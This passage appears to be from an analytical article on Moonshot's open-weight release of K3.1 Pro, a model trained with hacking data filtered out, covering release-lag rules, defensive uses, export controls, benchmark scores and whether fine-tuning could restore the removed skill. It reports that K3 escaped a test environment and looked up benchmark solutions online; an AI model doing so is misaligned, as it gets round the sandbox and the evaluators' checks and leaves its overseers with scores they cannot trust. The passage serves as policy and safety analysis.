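Three months is also a short lag for an open model. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was 4.3 months behind the frontier on 70 narrow hacking tests and just under seven months behind on long simulated attacks, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). A developer could therefore follow Moonshot's rule and still bring open models closer to the frontier than GLM-5.2 was.

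The rule as stated also has no upper limit. Once OpenAI's Astra, which is rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, has been public for three months, the same reasoning would permit releasing the weights of a model that is only slightly worse at hacking. Moonshot hasn't proposed to do this and might well set a limit.

Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders. A hospital or small manufacturer may depend on old software that no security expert has looked at for years, and with open weights it can have a model inspect the code without sending it to anyone. Moonshot also thinks these abilities should spread gradually. There is decent evidence that K3.1 Pro is useful for defence, since it scored 64 percent on the Cyber Index, up from K3's 41 percent, even after the hacking data was removed. But an intruder can use the same ability, and old software often goes unfixed.

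The company may also have had legal reasons. About a week before the announcement, China published draft export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools that discover vulnerabilities. The rules might not cover a general coding model, but a developer about to publish weights on a foreign website would have reason to be careful.

### K3.1 Pro after November 4

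Moonshot released the weights on Hugging Face on November 4, but outsiders can't repeat the exploit test because Moonshot keeps the tasks in-house. It has also kept the version trained with the hacking data left in, so nobody else can check the central comparison without training a model of this size twice.

Independent testers can still measure the released model on other benchmarks. The results from Artificial Analysis date from the launch, when K3.1 Pro was available only as a hosted model. On CyberGym-E2E-AA, the firm's version of a vulnerability benchmark, K3 scored 58 percent and K3.1 Pro scored 95 percent. The increase is consistent with Moonshot's account that hacking-related skill rose sharply despite the filter, but it doesn't show how much the filter limited the rise. By early December there was no sign of a government assessment of K3.1 Pro like the one of K3. ExploitBench would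 be the obvious place to start, because K3, GLM-5.3 and the leading US models already have scores on it.

Testers would also have to watch how the model gets its answers. Constantin reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping from a test environment and looking up a benchmark's solutions online. Moonshot's tasks use publicly disclosed flaws, and working exploits for some of them may be easy to find online.

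The most important missing test is fine-tuning. Moonshot has not reported trying to train the hacking skill back into K3.1 Pro, so it is unknown how long the removal would last against someone trying to undo it. Deep Ignorance found that filtering out biology data held up well against fine-tuning, but good training material is much easier to find for hacking than for biology. Security researchers publish detailed write-ups of their exploits, and practice challenges are free to download.

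Hardware is a more serious obstacle. Even heavily compressed, K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, far too much for a home computer, and fine-tuning needs more memory than running the model. That rules out most individuals, but a well-funded group could rent the machines.

Such a group might not bother. The version that kept the hacking data scored 90.5 percent, so an attacker who restored exactly what Moonshot removed would gain less than ten points on this test over the openly released model.
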